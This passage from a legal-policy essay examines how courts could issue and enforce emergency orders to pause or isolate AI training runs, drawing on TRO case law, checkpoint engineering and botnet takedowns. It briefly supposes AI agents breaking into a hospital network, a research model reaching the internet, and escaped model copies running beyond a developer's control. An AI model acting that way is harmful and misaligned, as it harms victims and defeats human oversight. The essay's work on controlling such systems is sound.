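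These reasons justify caution, but a judge can't work out from them what to order. The law professor Thomas Lee criticized the status quo doctrine in 2001, and by the time of *O Centro* one federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had stopped giving the status quo special attention. Seymour and five colleagues wanted to consider it only as part of the balance of harms. Judges would not have to decide what the status quo is if they used a method suggested by Douglas Laycock, a scholar of legal remedies whom Bray quotes. They would roughly sort harms by whether they are severe or slight and whether a court could ever repair them in kind after judgment.

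Bray (2025), in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, describes the preliminary injunction as a "hold in place" order that protects the remedies a court may need later. Brooks (2023) argues that judges should weigh the "option value" of an interim decision, meaning the choices it leaves open, along with the merits of the case. Protecting later remedies and choices is a better aim for an AI emergency order than preserving the status quo. Until the hearing, the court needs to keep the weights from spreading, preserve the evidence, and leave the developer able to resume. An order that does this is good enough, since Bray warns that trying to remove every possible harm in the meantime takes too long and produces too many mistakes.

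### The range of measures

A judge or official could choose among at least seven measures, which the table lists roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | What it prevents | Main cost | What nobody can undo | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs and weights | Loss of evidence | Storage and staff time | A leak of private data that the developer would have deleted | Users whose conversations are in the logs |
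| Forbid copying weights out | Spread of the model to other machines | Delayed transfers and off-site backups | Little, if copies inside the cluster remain lawful | Partners waiting for the model |
| Block outside network traffic | Intrusions from the cluster and theft over the network | Remote staff lose access, and jobs that need outside data stall | Missed deadlines | Anyone who uses a service that runs on the cluster |
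| Stop new jobs | New experiments and new groups of agents | Machines fall idle as existing jobs finish | Lost time | Other researchers who share the machines |
| Save a checkpoint and pause training | Further gains in the model's abilities | Idle chips and a later release | Lost time, and perhaps a lead over competitors | Customers waiting for the model |
| Stop public use | Harm through the public service | Lost revenue | Work that users could not do, including urgent work | Every business, hospital or person relying on the model |
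| Cut power | All computation on those machines | Unsaved work and a slow restart | Loss of whatever was only in memory, including evidence | Other customers on the same power supply |

The sequence of the measures depends on the facts, because stopping public use of a popular model could harm far more people than cutting power to a research cluster that serves no customers. The measures can also conflict. The first is meant to preserve evidence, but cutting the power as a precaution erases the machines' working memory, which may hold the best record of what an agent was doing.

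Even preserving logs affects outsiders. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in copyright suits by newspapers and authors. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments to users, who were not parties to the case. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. An AI emergency order could avoid much of this problem by covering only a few days of logs from the affected machines.

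No measure on the list prevents every danger, so the judge should match the order to the harm described in the evidence. If AI agents are attacking a hospital's network, blocking outside traffic stops the attack, while a pause in training might leave the agents running. If an employee might sell the weights, the judge should forbid copying and restrict access to storage, but can let the training continue. A pause is the right measure when the danger comes from the next few days of training, but an applicant will find that danger hard to prove.

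### What a pause does to a training run

Published measurements suggest that a pause is unlikely to ruin months of work, although a developer facing one will probably argue that it could. Large training runs already stop often. Because one faulty GPU can halt the whole job, engineers design these runs to restart from the latest checkpoint. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the speed of training, reports that the run failed unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day.

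*GoCkpt* (2025) divides the losses from an interruption into the time spent saving checkpoints, the work done since the last checkpoint, and the time needed to reload it. A failure at a random moment loses, on average, half the work done between checkpoints. A planned stop can avoid almost all of this loss, because engineers can save a checkpoint just before it.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, reports an average loss of 0.98 hours of training across 23 abnormal terminations. Operators lost only three to six minutes when they stopped a run shortly after a checkpoint, but they lost two to three hours when a run failed later in the interval between checkpoints. An order that allows time for a checkpoint could therefore save the developer a few hours of work, which would be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars on a very large cluster.

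Engineers often choose the interval between checkpoints with the Young/Daly formula:

T = √(2δM)

T is the best interval between checkpoints, δ is the time it takes to save one, and M is the average time between failures. The 504-GPU cluster averaged 56.2 hours between failures. If saving took one minute (an invented figure), the formula gives an interval of about 82 minutes. With the same saving time, a much larger cluster that failed every three hours should save about every 19 minutes. Larger runs therefore have reason to save more often, so they may lose less training time in a sudden stop, although each lost minute is more expensive.

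Saving and restarting can both be quick. *PHOENIX* (2026) measured 8.9 seconds to save a checkpoint of a small model with 2.3 billion weights on 64 machines, and 150 seconds to restart. The developer also had to repeat any training done since the last checkpoint, which was about 37 seconds' worth in one simulated failure and 82 minutes' worth in the other. For models with 40 billion weights, *TierCheck* (2026) reports that an existing system took about 36 seconds to load a checkpoint and redo the lost steps.

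Restarts take longer on larger clusters because the machines have to re-establish their connections before they can load the model. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, for 2,048 GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 might take longer, but the restart would still be a small part of the cost of a three-day pause, most of which would come from idle chips and a delayed product.

A checkpoint does not preserve everything. If the run trains agents by having them carry out tasks, a pause may leave tasks half finished, and an outside service may not let the agents continue where they stopped. A checkpoint can also be incomplete or corrupt, so engineers should verify it before they halt the run. Checkpoints are easy to move, which helps the developer recover from a mistaken order but also makes it possible to evade a valid one by resuming the run on another cluster.

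### Why the terms have to be specific

Rule 65(d), which Elias and colleagues reprint, requires a restraining order's terms to be specific and self-contained. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974). Wisconsin had committed Alberta Lessard to a mental hospital against her will, and she challenged the state's commitment laws. A federal court found the laws unconstitutional and wrote that she and others like her were entitled to an injunction against "the present Wisconsin scheme." More than nine months later, the court entered a one-sentence judgment "in accordance with the Opinion heretofore entered."

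By then nobody was sure what the state had to do. Lessard's lawyers had repeatedly accused officials of violating the decision, and both sides had eventually joined in asking the judges to explain it. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside. It reasoned that people who face punishment for disobeying an order must know exactly what it prohibits, and that an appeals court cannot review an order without knowing what it covers.

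A dockworkers' union faced a worse version of this problem a few years earlier. A federal judge in Philadelphia ordered the union "to comply with and to abide by" an arbitrator's award. The union's lawyer objected that the award contained only an abstract proposition and asked what the order required, but the judge would not explain. After another strike, the judge held the union in contempt and fined it $100,000 a day. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1967.

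AI orders could easily repeat these mistakes, because common technical words have several meanings. "Training" might cover only the first long run that produces a model, or also the later adjustments that make it follow instructions. It might also cover running the current model to generate data for the next one. "Copying" is ambiguous too, because saving a checkpoint copies the weights. If a judge ordered a developer to save a checkpoint and also forbade any copying of weights, the developer could not comply with both instructions.

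Florida's request that a court bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails has the same weakness. An engineer reading such an order would not know whether an improved version of an existing model counted as new, or whether a particular safeguard was good enough. The court would have to define both terms before it could fairly punish anyone for a violation.

### The order in xAI v. Li

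A TRO involving a leading AI developer shows how judges handle some of these problems. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued former employee Xuechen Li for allegedly breaching a confidentiality agreement. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California granted the TRO in *X.AI Corp v. Li* (2025) on September 2, 2025, signing a modified version of a proposed order. The confidential files in dispute posed the same problem as model weights, since they were easy to copy and the court could not make them secret again.

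The order required Li, within three business days, to hand over control of personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and remove xAI's information. Li also had to provide passwords and a written list of every place where the information was or had been. In the meantime, Li could not copy, transfer or use the information, or delete anything related to it. Judges are supposed to be cautious about ordering people to take action at this stage, but without the list xAI could not have known how many copies existed.

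Two limits made the order less intrusive. It covered only devices and accounts that Li had created or used since joining xAI, and it let Li buy new devices and open new accounts as long as nothing moved to them from the old ones. An order against an AI developer could similarly restrict one cluster and leave the others alone.

Other terms were much too broad. Li could not discuss generative AI with any officer, employee, supplier, consultant or customer of OpenAI or any other xAI competitor, and "customer", read literally, includes anybody who pays for ChatGPT. Li also could not work on generative AI for a competitor until xAI, the applicant, confirmed that its information was gone, so xAI controlled when that restriction ended unless the whole order expired first. In an AI emergency order, a court or an independent examiner should make that decision, because an applicant who benefits from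 the restriction has little reason to hurry.

The order also relied on other documents. It defined "Confidential Information" by referring to Li's employment agreement, although the judge required xAI to attach a copy. Another provision prohibited violations of the agreement "as detailed in the Complaint," which is hard to reconcile with Rule 65(d).

The order would expire at 9:00 p.m. on October 7, eleven hours after the start of a hearing on a preliminary injunction. That was 35 days after Judge Lin issued it, longer than the ordinary maximum of 28 days, but the parties had agreed to the date.

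The order also accounted for the chance that Li might invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and refuse to hand over passwords or answer questions. Companies do not have that right, so a court could require a developer to produce its logs and a list of where it keeps its weights, even if an individual engineer refused to testify.

### Who has to obey

A developer often does not control all the machines it uses. It may rent a cluster from a cloud company, which may in turn lease the building from a data-center operator. Besides the parties and their own people, Rule 65 binds only those who know of the order and are in "active concert or participation" with them. A cloud company that knew about a pause and helped the developer move the training run to another cluster would clearly be at risk of contempt. A rival lab would face the same risk if it knowingly helped an employee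 violate an order like the one against Li.

It is less clear whether the cloud company must do anything if it simply keeps the machines running. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family won an injunction requiring the people who had written defamatory posts to remove them. When they did not respond, the family tried to enforce the injunction against the website's operator. A federal appeals court held that the operator was not bound, because doing nothing after learning of an injunction is not active participation. A cloud company could make the same argument if a judge had ordered only the developer to disconnect the cluster.

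The safest solution is to name the cloud company as a party and state exactly what it must do. A federal court may also be able to use the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders in support of their own authority. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that made a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The company was closely connected to the matter, the help required little effort, and the FBI could not have recorded the numbers without it. Disconnecting one customer's machines may be comparable, but shutting down a building that many customers share probably is not. A new statute could remove the uncertainty by listing cloud companies and data-center operators among those who must carry out an order once they receive it.

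A court can bind people and companies, but an AI agent is neither, so the order should also bar the developer from letting any automated process do what the order forbids its employees to do.

### A vague order and a model order

Suppose that agents from a training run have broken into a hospital's computers. A tired judge might sign an order like this one:

> Developer shall immediately cease all unsafe training and secure its systems, as described in the complaint, until the danger has passed.

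The developer's engineers would not know which training was unsafe, whether they could still make backups, or whether they should cut the power. The cloud company would not know whether the order applied to it. The order also has no expiry date and relies on the complaint to explain what the developer must do.

A better order for the same invented emergency might read:

> **Issued at 4:00 p.m. Eastern time on March 2, 2027**
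>
> 1. **Reasons.** Since 2:10 a.m., AI agents from training run R, on Cluster A, have entered Hospital's network without permission. Hospital's logs and Developer's logs record the same connections. Hospital told Developer at 9:00 a.m., but Developer left the agents running. Hospital is likely to prove a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The agents could copy patient records before a full hearing, and no later judgment could make those records private again. Developer's lawyer joined today's hearing by phone.
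> 2. **Network.** By 6:00 p.m. today, Developer and Cloud Host must block all traffic between Cluster A and every computer outside it. They may keep one connection open for engineers carrying out this order, and must record everything that passes through it.
> 3. **Weights.** Developer must not copy or move the weights from run R off Cluster A, or allow any person or automated process to do so. Developer may save checkpoints within Cluster A.
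> 4. **Training.** Run R may continue on Cluster A if the block is working by 6:00 p.m. If it is not, Developer must save a checkpoint, verify that it is complete, and run no further training steps until the block works. Run R includes any run, on any machine, that starts from one of its checkpoints.
> 5. **Evidence.** Developer and Cloud Host must keep all of Cluster A's logs since March 1 and every checkpoint from that period. Before they switch off or restart any machine that ran the agents, they must copy its memory, unless waiting would endanger somebody's life.
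> 6. **List of copies.** By noon on March 4, Developer must file a sworn list of every place outside Cluster A that holds weights from run R.
> 7. **Limits.** This order does not restrict Developer's work on other models or Cloud Host's service to other customers.
> 8. **Bond.** This order takes effect when Hospital posts a bond of $500,000.
> 9. **Hearing and expiry.** The court will hear both sides at 10:00 a.m. on March 8, when Hospital must justify any longer order. This order expires at 4:00 p.m. on March 9, 2027.

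The model order isolates the cluster first and pauses training only if the isolation fails, because the evidence concerns an intrusion and does not address what the finished model might be able to do. A judge with evidence that the finished model could be dangerous could replace the fourth paragraph with an unconditional pause. The list of copies, which comes from the order in *Li*, matters because isolating Cluster A would achieve little if the agents had already sent the weights elsewhere.

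The court could also ask both sides to propose milestones before the hearing, a practice Bray recommends for preliminary injunctions. A milestone might be two days without an attempted outside connection, or an independent engineer's confirmation that the hospital's network is clean. Meeting the milestones would give the judge better evidence than the parties' assurances, but it would not end the order automatically.

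A precise order is easier to evade than a broad one. The developer might continue the dangerous activity in a way the judge had not thought of, or the agents might already be running on an unreported second cluster. The judge can deal with this by amending the order within hours, as long as the applicant can reach the court at night and the developer has to report what it finds.

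## Carrying out the order within hours

Even a well-drafted order has no effect until it reaches somebody who can stop the machines. Two cases from the spring of 2025 show how fast federal judges can act, and how an order can still fail. Both concerned the Trump administration's use of the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport Venezuelans it accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. An American judge might have been unable to get the detainees back once they were in a foreign prison. A judge would have the same problem with model weights copied to a server abroad.

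### The flights to El Salvador

On Saturday, March 15, 2025, five Venezuelans in immigration custody in Texas asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia for a TRO. Judge James Boasberg later described the day's events in *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025).

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:12 a.m. | The five detainees sue, then ask for a TRO |
| About 8:00 a.m. | Boasberg learns that he has the case and looks for the government's lawyers |
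| 9:40 a.m. | He issues an ex parte TRO protecting the five |
| 10:15 a.m. | Their lawyers ask for an order covering everyone in the same position; the government wants to wait until Monday |
| Just after 11:00 a.m. | Boasberg sets a hearing for 5:00 p.m. |
| 5:22 p.m. | He adjourns the hearing so the government's lawyer can find out whether deportations are under way |
| About 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. | Two planes take off from Texas |
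| About 6:45 p.m. | He forbids the deportations and says that anyone in the air must come back |
| 7:25 p.m. | He enters a written order against "removing" the detainees |
| 7:37 and 8:10 p.m. | The planes land in Honduras |
| 12:10 and 12:18 a.m. | The planes land in El Salvador, where most of the passengers go to prison |

The morning order worked. Boasberg issued it less than two hours after learning that he had the case. A government lawyer soon confirmed by email that the relevant agencies had the order, and officials took several of the five off the planes.

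The evening order also came in time, but it failed. The planes reached El Salvador more than five hours after Boasberg spoke, having spent much of that time on the ground in Honduras, and officials still handed over most of the passengers.

Boasberg had orally instructed the government to bring people back, but his written order did not repeat the instruction. Government lawyers argued that the written order did not cover the passengers because they had already been "removed" when they left American airspace, according to OPB's *Trump officials and judge face off over flights to El Salvador* (2025). Boasberg replied that everyone at the hearing had understood removal to mean a handover to foreign custody.

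Two of three appeals judges sided with the government in April 2026, but the full court has since vacated their decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit (2-1): Contempt Proceedings Regarding Tren de Aragua Deportations* (2026) prints extracts from their opinions. Judge Justin Walker relied on Boasberg's remark in court that the lawyers need not "race to write it down" because a written order would follow. Walker thought this meant the written order had replaced the oral one.

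An AI emergency order could have the same gap. Suppose a judge forbids a developer from copying weights off a cluster when a transfer is already half finished, or when the files have already reached another of the developer's data centers. The developer could say that the copying happened before the order. The judge should therefore specify what must happen to transfers already under way, and to copies that have left the cluster but are still within the developer's control.

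### An order shortly before midnight

A month later, on April 17, a federal district judge in Texas refused a TRO to two other Venezuelan detainees, whom the government had promised not to deport while their cases were pending. The lawyers alleged that, hours later, officials told other detainees they would leave "tonight or tomorrow." The lawyers phoned the court and demanded to speak to the judge, who refused to hear from one side alone and said the government would have 24 hours to answer any emergency motion.

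The lawyers filed their emergency motion at 12:34 a.m. Central time on April 18. At 12:48 p.m. they asked for a ruling or a conference by 1:30, and at 3:02 p.m. they appealed. They also applied to the U.S. Supreme Court. That evening, at a separate hearing in Washington, a government lawyer told Boasberg that nobody in the group would be deported that day, but reserved the right to start the next day. At 11:52 p.m., eight minutes before that day began in Texas and 23 hours and 18 minutes after the motion was filed, the Supreme Court ordered the government not to remove anyone in the group. This order held, although officials had apparently driven some detainees to an airport that afternoon before bringing them back.

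The judges disagreed about how long the district judge had delayed. The Fifth Circuit counted 42 minutes, from the request for a quick ruling to the deadline the lawyers had set, and dismissed the appeal. The Supreme Court majority in *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025) counted 14 hours and 28 minutes, from the emergency motion to the appeal. It held that doing nothing for that long in such an urgent case had the practical effect of refusing an injunction, so the detainees could appeal.

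Justice Alito, in a dissent that Justice Thomas joined, counted 133 minutes from the lawyers' first warning that they would appeal. He also thought the evidence of imminent deportation was weak. Its most specific item was a lawyer's account of a phone call in which an unidentified detainee repeated what immigration officers had said. After the Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court, an opinion in the Fifth Circuit (2025) defended the district judge for being ready to rule once the government answered.

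Alito had a point, because a rule that treats silence as refusal lets applicants with thin evidence pressure a judge. But giving the government 24 hours to reply is no use if the harm may happen in that time. The district judge could have barred deportations until the government replied, which would have delayed them by a day at most without committing the court to anything further.

### What a duty judge would need

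In *J.G.G.*, the morning order came eight and a half hours after the lawsuit was filed, and Boasberg didn't know about the case for nearly seven of those hours. A court that handles AI emergency orders would need a duty judge whom applicants can phone at any hour, and a deadline for that judge to act. A statute could, for example, give the judge four hours to grant the order, refuse it, or freeze the situation until a hearing, and allow an appeal if the judge does none of these.

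Judges should probably use short freezes more often. The planes left Texas while Boasberg was waiting for the government to tell him whether any were leaving. An order at 11:00 a.m. forbidding departures until the end of the hearing would have come six hours before they took off. He knew much less at that point, and the government had not yet published the proclamation authorizing the deportations. But the government had declined to say whether it would hold off on deportations, and a freeze of a few hours needs less evidence than a 14-day order. In an AI case, the judge could bar transfers of the weights until the video call ends.

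Deadlines can run from an oral order, but the judge should read out the exact terms, have the other side repeat them, and send the same words in writing within minutes. The written version should state whether it replaces the oral one.

The lawyer at the hearing is often the wrong person to receive the order. The government's lawyer told Boasberg at 6:00 p.m. that he had no flight details to share, and a developer's lawyer may have no idea which engineer controls a cluster. A statute could require large developers and cloud companies to keep someone on call with the authority to halt a job. That person would confirm receipt within, say, 15 minutes and then report what the staff had done. They would also need a way to verify the order, such as calling the court back on a known number, because a forged order would be an easy way to sabotage a competitor.

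### Seizing computers without warning

These arrangements depend on the developer's cooperation. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let a federal judge send officers to seize computers and other property without warning, to stop a stolen business secret from spreading. The applicant must show, among other things, that the other side would evade an ordinary TRO and would hide or destroy the material if warned.

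Congress put a federal law enforcement officer, such as a deputy U.S. marshal, in charge of the seizure and barred the applicant from taking part. The court can let a technical expert help if the expert has no ties to the applicant and signs a confidentiality agreement. The judge must order the narrowest seizure that will work, set the hours for it, and say whether officers may force their way into locked areas. The court keeps whatever the officers take, and nobody may connect a seized drive to a network before the hearing unless both sides agree. The hearing must take place within seven days, and the applicant bears the burden of proof.

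The ban on reconnecting seized drives is cluster isolation on a very small scale. Marshals can carry away a laptop, but they would have to secure a cluster of 100,000 accelerators where it stands. An expert would take over the network switches and the administrators' accounts while the operator's staff kept the cooling running. A judge could not organize this from scratch overnight, so the plan and a list of suitable experts would have to be ready beforehand.

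The Act would rarely help against a developer, because only the owner of a trade secret can ask for a seizure. A developer could use it against a thief who had its weights, but an official or a hospital could not use it to stop the developer's own model. Judges have also used the power sparingly. In 2016 a judge in New York sent marshals to seize a financial firm's contact lists from the computer of a former employee who had ignored an ordinary restraining order. The next year a judge in California refused to order a seizure because ordering the person to bring the devices to court was enough.

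### Microsoft's orders and the No-IP outage

Since 2010, Microsoft has used ordinary TROs to cut off botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Microsoft's lawyers typically sue unnamed defendants and ask for a secret ex parte order, because criminals with advance notice could move to other servers. The judge directs the order to companies the criminals depend on. In February 2010, a federal judge in Virginia ordered the company that runs the .com registry to disable 277 domain names used by the Waledac botnet. In March 2011, marshals and Microsoft staff seized servers controlling another botnet, Rustock, from hosting companies in seven American cities, and network providers cut off the addresses those servers had used.

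In 2014 the method went badly wrong. No-IP, a service run by a company in Reno, Nevada, gives a fixed name to a computer whose numerical internet address keeps changing. People use it to reach home security cameras and small servers, but criminals were also using it to control infected machines. Microsoft said that over the previous year it had detected 7.4 million infections by two families of malicious software, and it linked more than 18,000 No-IP addresses to them.

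On June 19, Microsoft sued No-IP and two men it accused of creating and spreading the software. A federal judge in Nevada issued a TRO on June 26 without hearing from No-IP. On June 30, Microsoft took control of 23 of the service's domains. It planned to block the malicious addresses and let everyone else's traffic through, but legitimate addresses stopped working too. No-IP said this happened because Microsoft's servers could not handle the volume.

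No-IP estimated that the takeover had knocked about 4 million addresses offline, and said that only about 2,000 of the addresses on Microsoft's list were still active. By No-IP's figures, Microsoft disrupted about 2,000 addresses for every active malicious one. Even if all 18,000 listed addresses were active, the ratio was more than 200 to one. Microsoft acknowledged only that a technical error had temporarily cut off some customers, and said that it had restored all service by 6:00 the next morning. No-IP said customers were still offline.

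Microsoft returned the domains within days and settled with No-IP on July 9. It accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals and acknowledged the outage. The security company Kaspersky estimated that the operation had disrupted at least a quarter of the sophisticated hacking groups the company was tracking.

Secrecy made more sense against anonymous criminals than against No-IP, an established company that said it would have removed the addresses if Microsoft had asked. It also meant that nobody who knew No-IP's traffic could check whether Microsoft's plan would work. An agency that reconfigured an AI company's network could easily make a similar mistake and cut off hospitals that use the same machines. Unless there is evidence that the operator would resist, its own engineers should make the change while an independent expert watches. Microsoft had 11 days between filing the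 lawsuit and taking over the domains, enough time for a trial run. An AI emergency order might allow two hours, so developers and cloud companies should rehearse the cutoff in advance.

### What developers can already stop

At least one developer has built much of the machinery a pause order would need. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

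At OpenAI, deciding to halt a training run could take an hour, about 100 times as long as the halt itself. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the company designed its monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the run. An outside order would skip some of these steps, but only if officials or victims had noticed the problem themselves.

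OpenAI has also paused for longer, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Those 11 days are close to the 14-day limit on a TRO. A developer that claims a two-week order would ruin it will have to explain why OpenAI could manage a similar pause. This seems to be the pause OpenAI cited in response to the motion Florida filed on September 28. If so, it ended three days after the filing.

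But OpenAI chose when to stop and wanted the halt to work. The 35-second system also cannot stop a job it does not control, such as one on an unreported cluster or an escaped copy of the model. Stopping a model's output does not secure its weights. A smaller developer that rents machines from several cloud companies might take hours to find every job.

### Checking that the machines have stopped

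Boasberg asked the government five basic questions about the March 15 flights, such as when the planes took off and how many people were on them. The government postponed its answers several times and then invoked the state-secrets privilege, so he had to rely on flight-tracking data to work out what had happened. An AI emergency order should specify which records will prove compliance, and someone other than the developer should supply them where possible.

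Cluster isolation is the easiest measure to check. The cloud company or data-center operator can measure the traffic on the cluster's outside links, and an engineer can inspect the cables and switches.

A pause is harder to verify. The developer could give the court a cryptographic hash of the last checkpoint, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if the file were altered. An expert could later confirm that the checkpoint was the same and look for newer ones, but this would not rule out a second copy training elsewhere. Electricity meters would help verify a complete shutdown, since idle chips use far less power, but they could not distinguish the forbidden run from work the order allowed on the same machines.

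Nobody can fully verify compliance with a ban on copying. Network logs may record a large transfer, but they may not record an employee leaving with a drive. The court would have to rely partly on sworn statements and the threat of punishment.

### Punishing disobedience

Judges enforce their orders through contempt of court. Civil contempt pressures someone to comply, often through a fine that grows every day until they do. Criminal contempt punishes a past violation. It requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the order was clear and reasonably specific and that the defendant willfully violated it.

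The size of a civil fine matters because obeying the order can be expensive. In the earlier invented example, idling the 100,000-chip cluster would cost $6 million a day, so paying a fine of $1 million a day would be cheaper than stopping.

A developer that thinks an order is unlawful must still obey it until a court lifts it. In April 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court vacated Boasberg's orders because the detainees had sued in the wrong court, but Boasberg ruled that this did not excuse violating the orders in March. The rule has two narrow exceptions, one for orders that are transparently invalid and one for people who had no opportunity for effective review before they violated the order. A developer with two hours to comply might claim the second exception, so it should also be able to phone the duty judge.

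Criminal contempt can be slow. Boasberg found probable cause for it in April 2025, but an appeals panel threw out that finding in August. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the TRO was too unclear to support criminal contempt, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Boasberg resumed the inquiry and summoned witnesses in December. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Summons DOJ Lawyers for Testimony in Contempt Probe* (2025) reported that a written statement from Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, had not given him enough information to decide whether her violation was willful.

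Another panel ordered the judge to stop his contempt inquiry in April 2026. The full D.C. Circuit set that decision aside in June but kept the inquiry on hold (*In re Trump*, 2026). At the argument on September 29, the judges often seemed deeply skeptical of the government's case but did not say when they would rule, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). By then more than 18 months had passed since the flights, and no court had punished anyone.

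An AI company probably could not delay for that long. The dispute in *J.G.G.* is largely about whether a judge may investigate senior officials' decisions on national security and diplomacy, and a company has no such defense. The same problem could arise if the government owned the cluster. Under an agency-first procedure, the agency could not hold anyone in contempt, so it would have to rely on penalties like those in the AI Kill Switch Act or ask a court to enforce its order.

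Punishment also comes too late if the weights have already left the cluster. That is another reason to name the cloud company in the order, since the company can often disconnect the cluster on its own and usually has much less to gain from continuing the training run.

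## Holding the follow-up hearing and ending the order

American law requires ex parte orders to have an expiry date and a prompt follow-up hearing, largely because of how judges once handled strikes.

### How judges ended strikes

Lindley, Bronson and White, in *Appealing Temporary Restraining Orders*, trace the modern TRO to a federal statute of 1872. A judge who saw a danger of irreparable injury could restrain the defendant until the court ruled on the request for an injunction, with no time limit. The defendant often received the order and the notice of the hearing at the same time.

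This was useful to anyone who wanted to stop a strike. In July 1894 the federal government obtained an ex parte injunction in Chicago against the American Railway Union, whose members were refusing to handle trains with Pullman sleeping cars. The order barred the union's leaders from urging workers to join the boycott, even by telegram. The authorities soon arrested the union's president, Eugene Debs, who later told a federal commission that the courts, not the soldiers, had ended the strike. His account is incomplete, because troops had also reached Chicago. The strike had been over for many months when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the injunction in 1895, so a contrary ruling would not have revived it.

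*The Labor Injunction* (1930), by Felix Frankfurter and Nathan Greene, examined 118 federal labor cases reported between 1901 and 1928. Judges issued ex parte restraining orders in 70 of them. The employer supported its complaint with affidavits in only 12 of those 70. In the other 58, the judge relied on the complaint alone, and the person who swore to it often had no first-hand knowledge of the facts.

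Frankfurter and Greene also explained why a short halt to a strike could decide the whole dispute. The order stops only the workers, while the employer goes on hiring replacements and filling customers' orders. Even if a judge later lifts the order, strikers who have gone back to work or become discouraged are hard to call out again.

In 1912 the U.S. Supreme Court adopted a rule requiring a hearing within ten days of an order issued without notice, and two years later Congress put a ten-day limit into section 17 of the Clayton Act. This helped unions less than they had hoped, because a judge could still replace the expiring order with a preliminary injunction that had no fixed end, often after reading conflicting affidavits and hearing no witnesses. The Supreme Court also narrowly interpreted another section of the Act that was supposed to protect peaceful strikes.

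The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 took away most of the federal courts' power to stop peaceful strikes. It required witnesses in open court, cross-examination and specific written findings for the labor injunctions that remained. A judge can still issue an order without notice, but only on sworn testimony that would justify an injunction if nobody contradicted it. The order becomes void after five days, down from the earlier limit of ten. Congress has lengthened the limits on emergency wiretaps and pollution orders.

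A training run survives an interruption better than a strike does, because it can resume from a saved checkpoint, while strikers can lose morale. Frankfurter and Greene's point about one-sided restraint applies more directly to AI orders, because competitors can keep training while one company waits for its hearing. The case for a short limit on AI orders therefore depends mostly on how weak the first day's evidence is, and less on the risk of ruining the project.

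### From the order to the hearing

In the invented hospital emergency, the parties would have six days to prepare, from the order on March 2 to the hearing on March 8.

The hospital should hand over its evidence within a day, including the raw logs behind its expert's summary. The developer should produce its records of the agents' activity by the same deadline. In an ordinary federal lawsuit the parties exchange no evidence for weeks, so the judge would have to order faster disclosure. Some of this material would help a competitor or a hacker, so judges usually let only outside lawyers and experts see it, and only if they promise in writing not to use it outside the case.

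The independent experts would spend the next few days checking the disputed facts. They could compare the two sets of logs, look for traces of the agents on the hospital's network, and rerun any test the applicant relies on, using the same checkpoint and safeguards. If the judge formally appoints an expert witness, the federal rules of evidence require the expert to tell both sides of any findings and allow either side to cross-examine the expert. The developer should also be able to cross-examine the advisers who gave the judge quick answers on the first day.

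Classified evidence is harder to handle, because an intelligence agency might know that a foreign government had obtained the weights but be unwilling to reveal how it found out. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell four wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified part. British courts go further in some terrorism cases by letting a security-cleared special advocate see the secret evidence and argue for the suspect. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that suspects must also be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

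An AI statute could combine these methods by giving the developer an unclassified summary and letting a lawyer with a security clearance challenge the rest. If a summary would reveal too much, the judge should not extend a pause based on the secret evidence alone. This rule would occasionally require the judge to lift a justified order. But many facts about the developer's own system will be in its logs, which officials can cite without revealing a source.

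### The hearing and its outcomes

At the hearing, the applicant has to justify every restriction it wants to keep. The hospital would have to show that it is likely to win its computer-intrusion claim and that the agents would probably return if the cluster reconnected. To pause run R as well, it would need evidence that further training is dangerous.

The developer does not have to prove that its model is safe, which may be impossible. It should still have to disclose facts that only it knows, such as where it keeps copies of the weights and what it has changed since the intrusion. If it refuses without a good reason, the judge may infer that the facts would hurt its case.

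Judges can decide on a preliminary injunction from written statements, but disputes over AI logs need live witnesses. An engineer who writes that the agents "no longer have network access" may mean only that someone deleted one password. Cross-examination would quickly reveal this. The Norris-LaGuardia Act's witness requirement seems worth copying for any AI order that lasts beyond the first hearing.

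The judge then has three main choices:

- **Dissolve the order.** This is right if the applicant has not made its case, or if the danger has passed and is unlikely to return.
- **Narrow it.** The developer may have removed the agents' credentials while the experts are still searching for copies of the weights. The judge could reopen the network but keep the ban on moving weights.
- **Convert it to a preliminary injunction.** The judge should reconsider each term instead of changing the date on the old order, and explain the new one in written findings.

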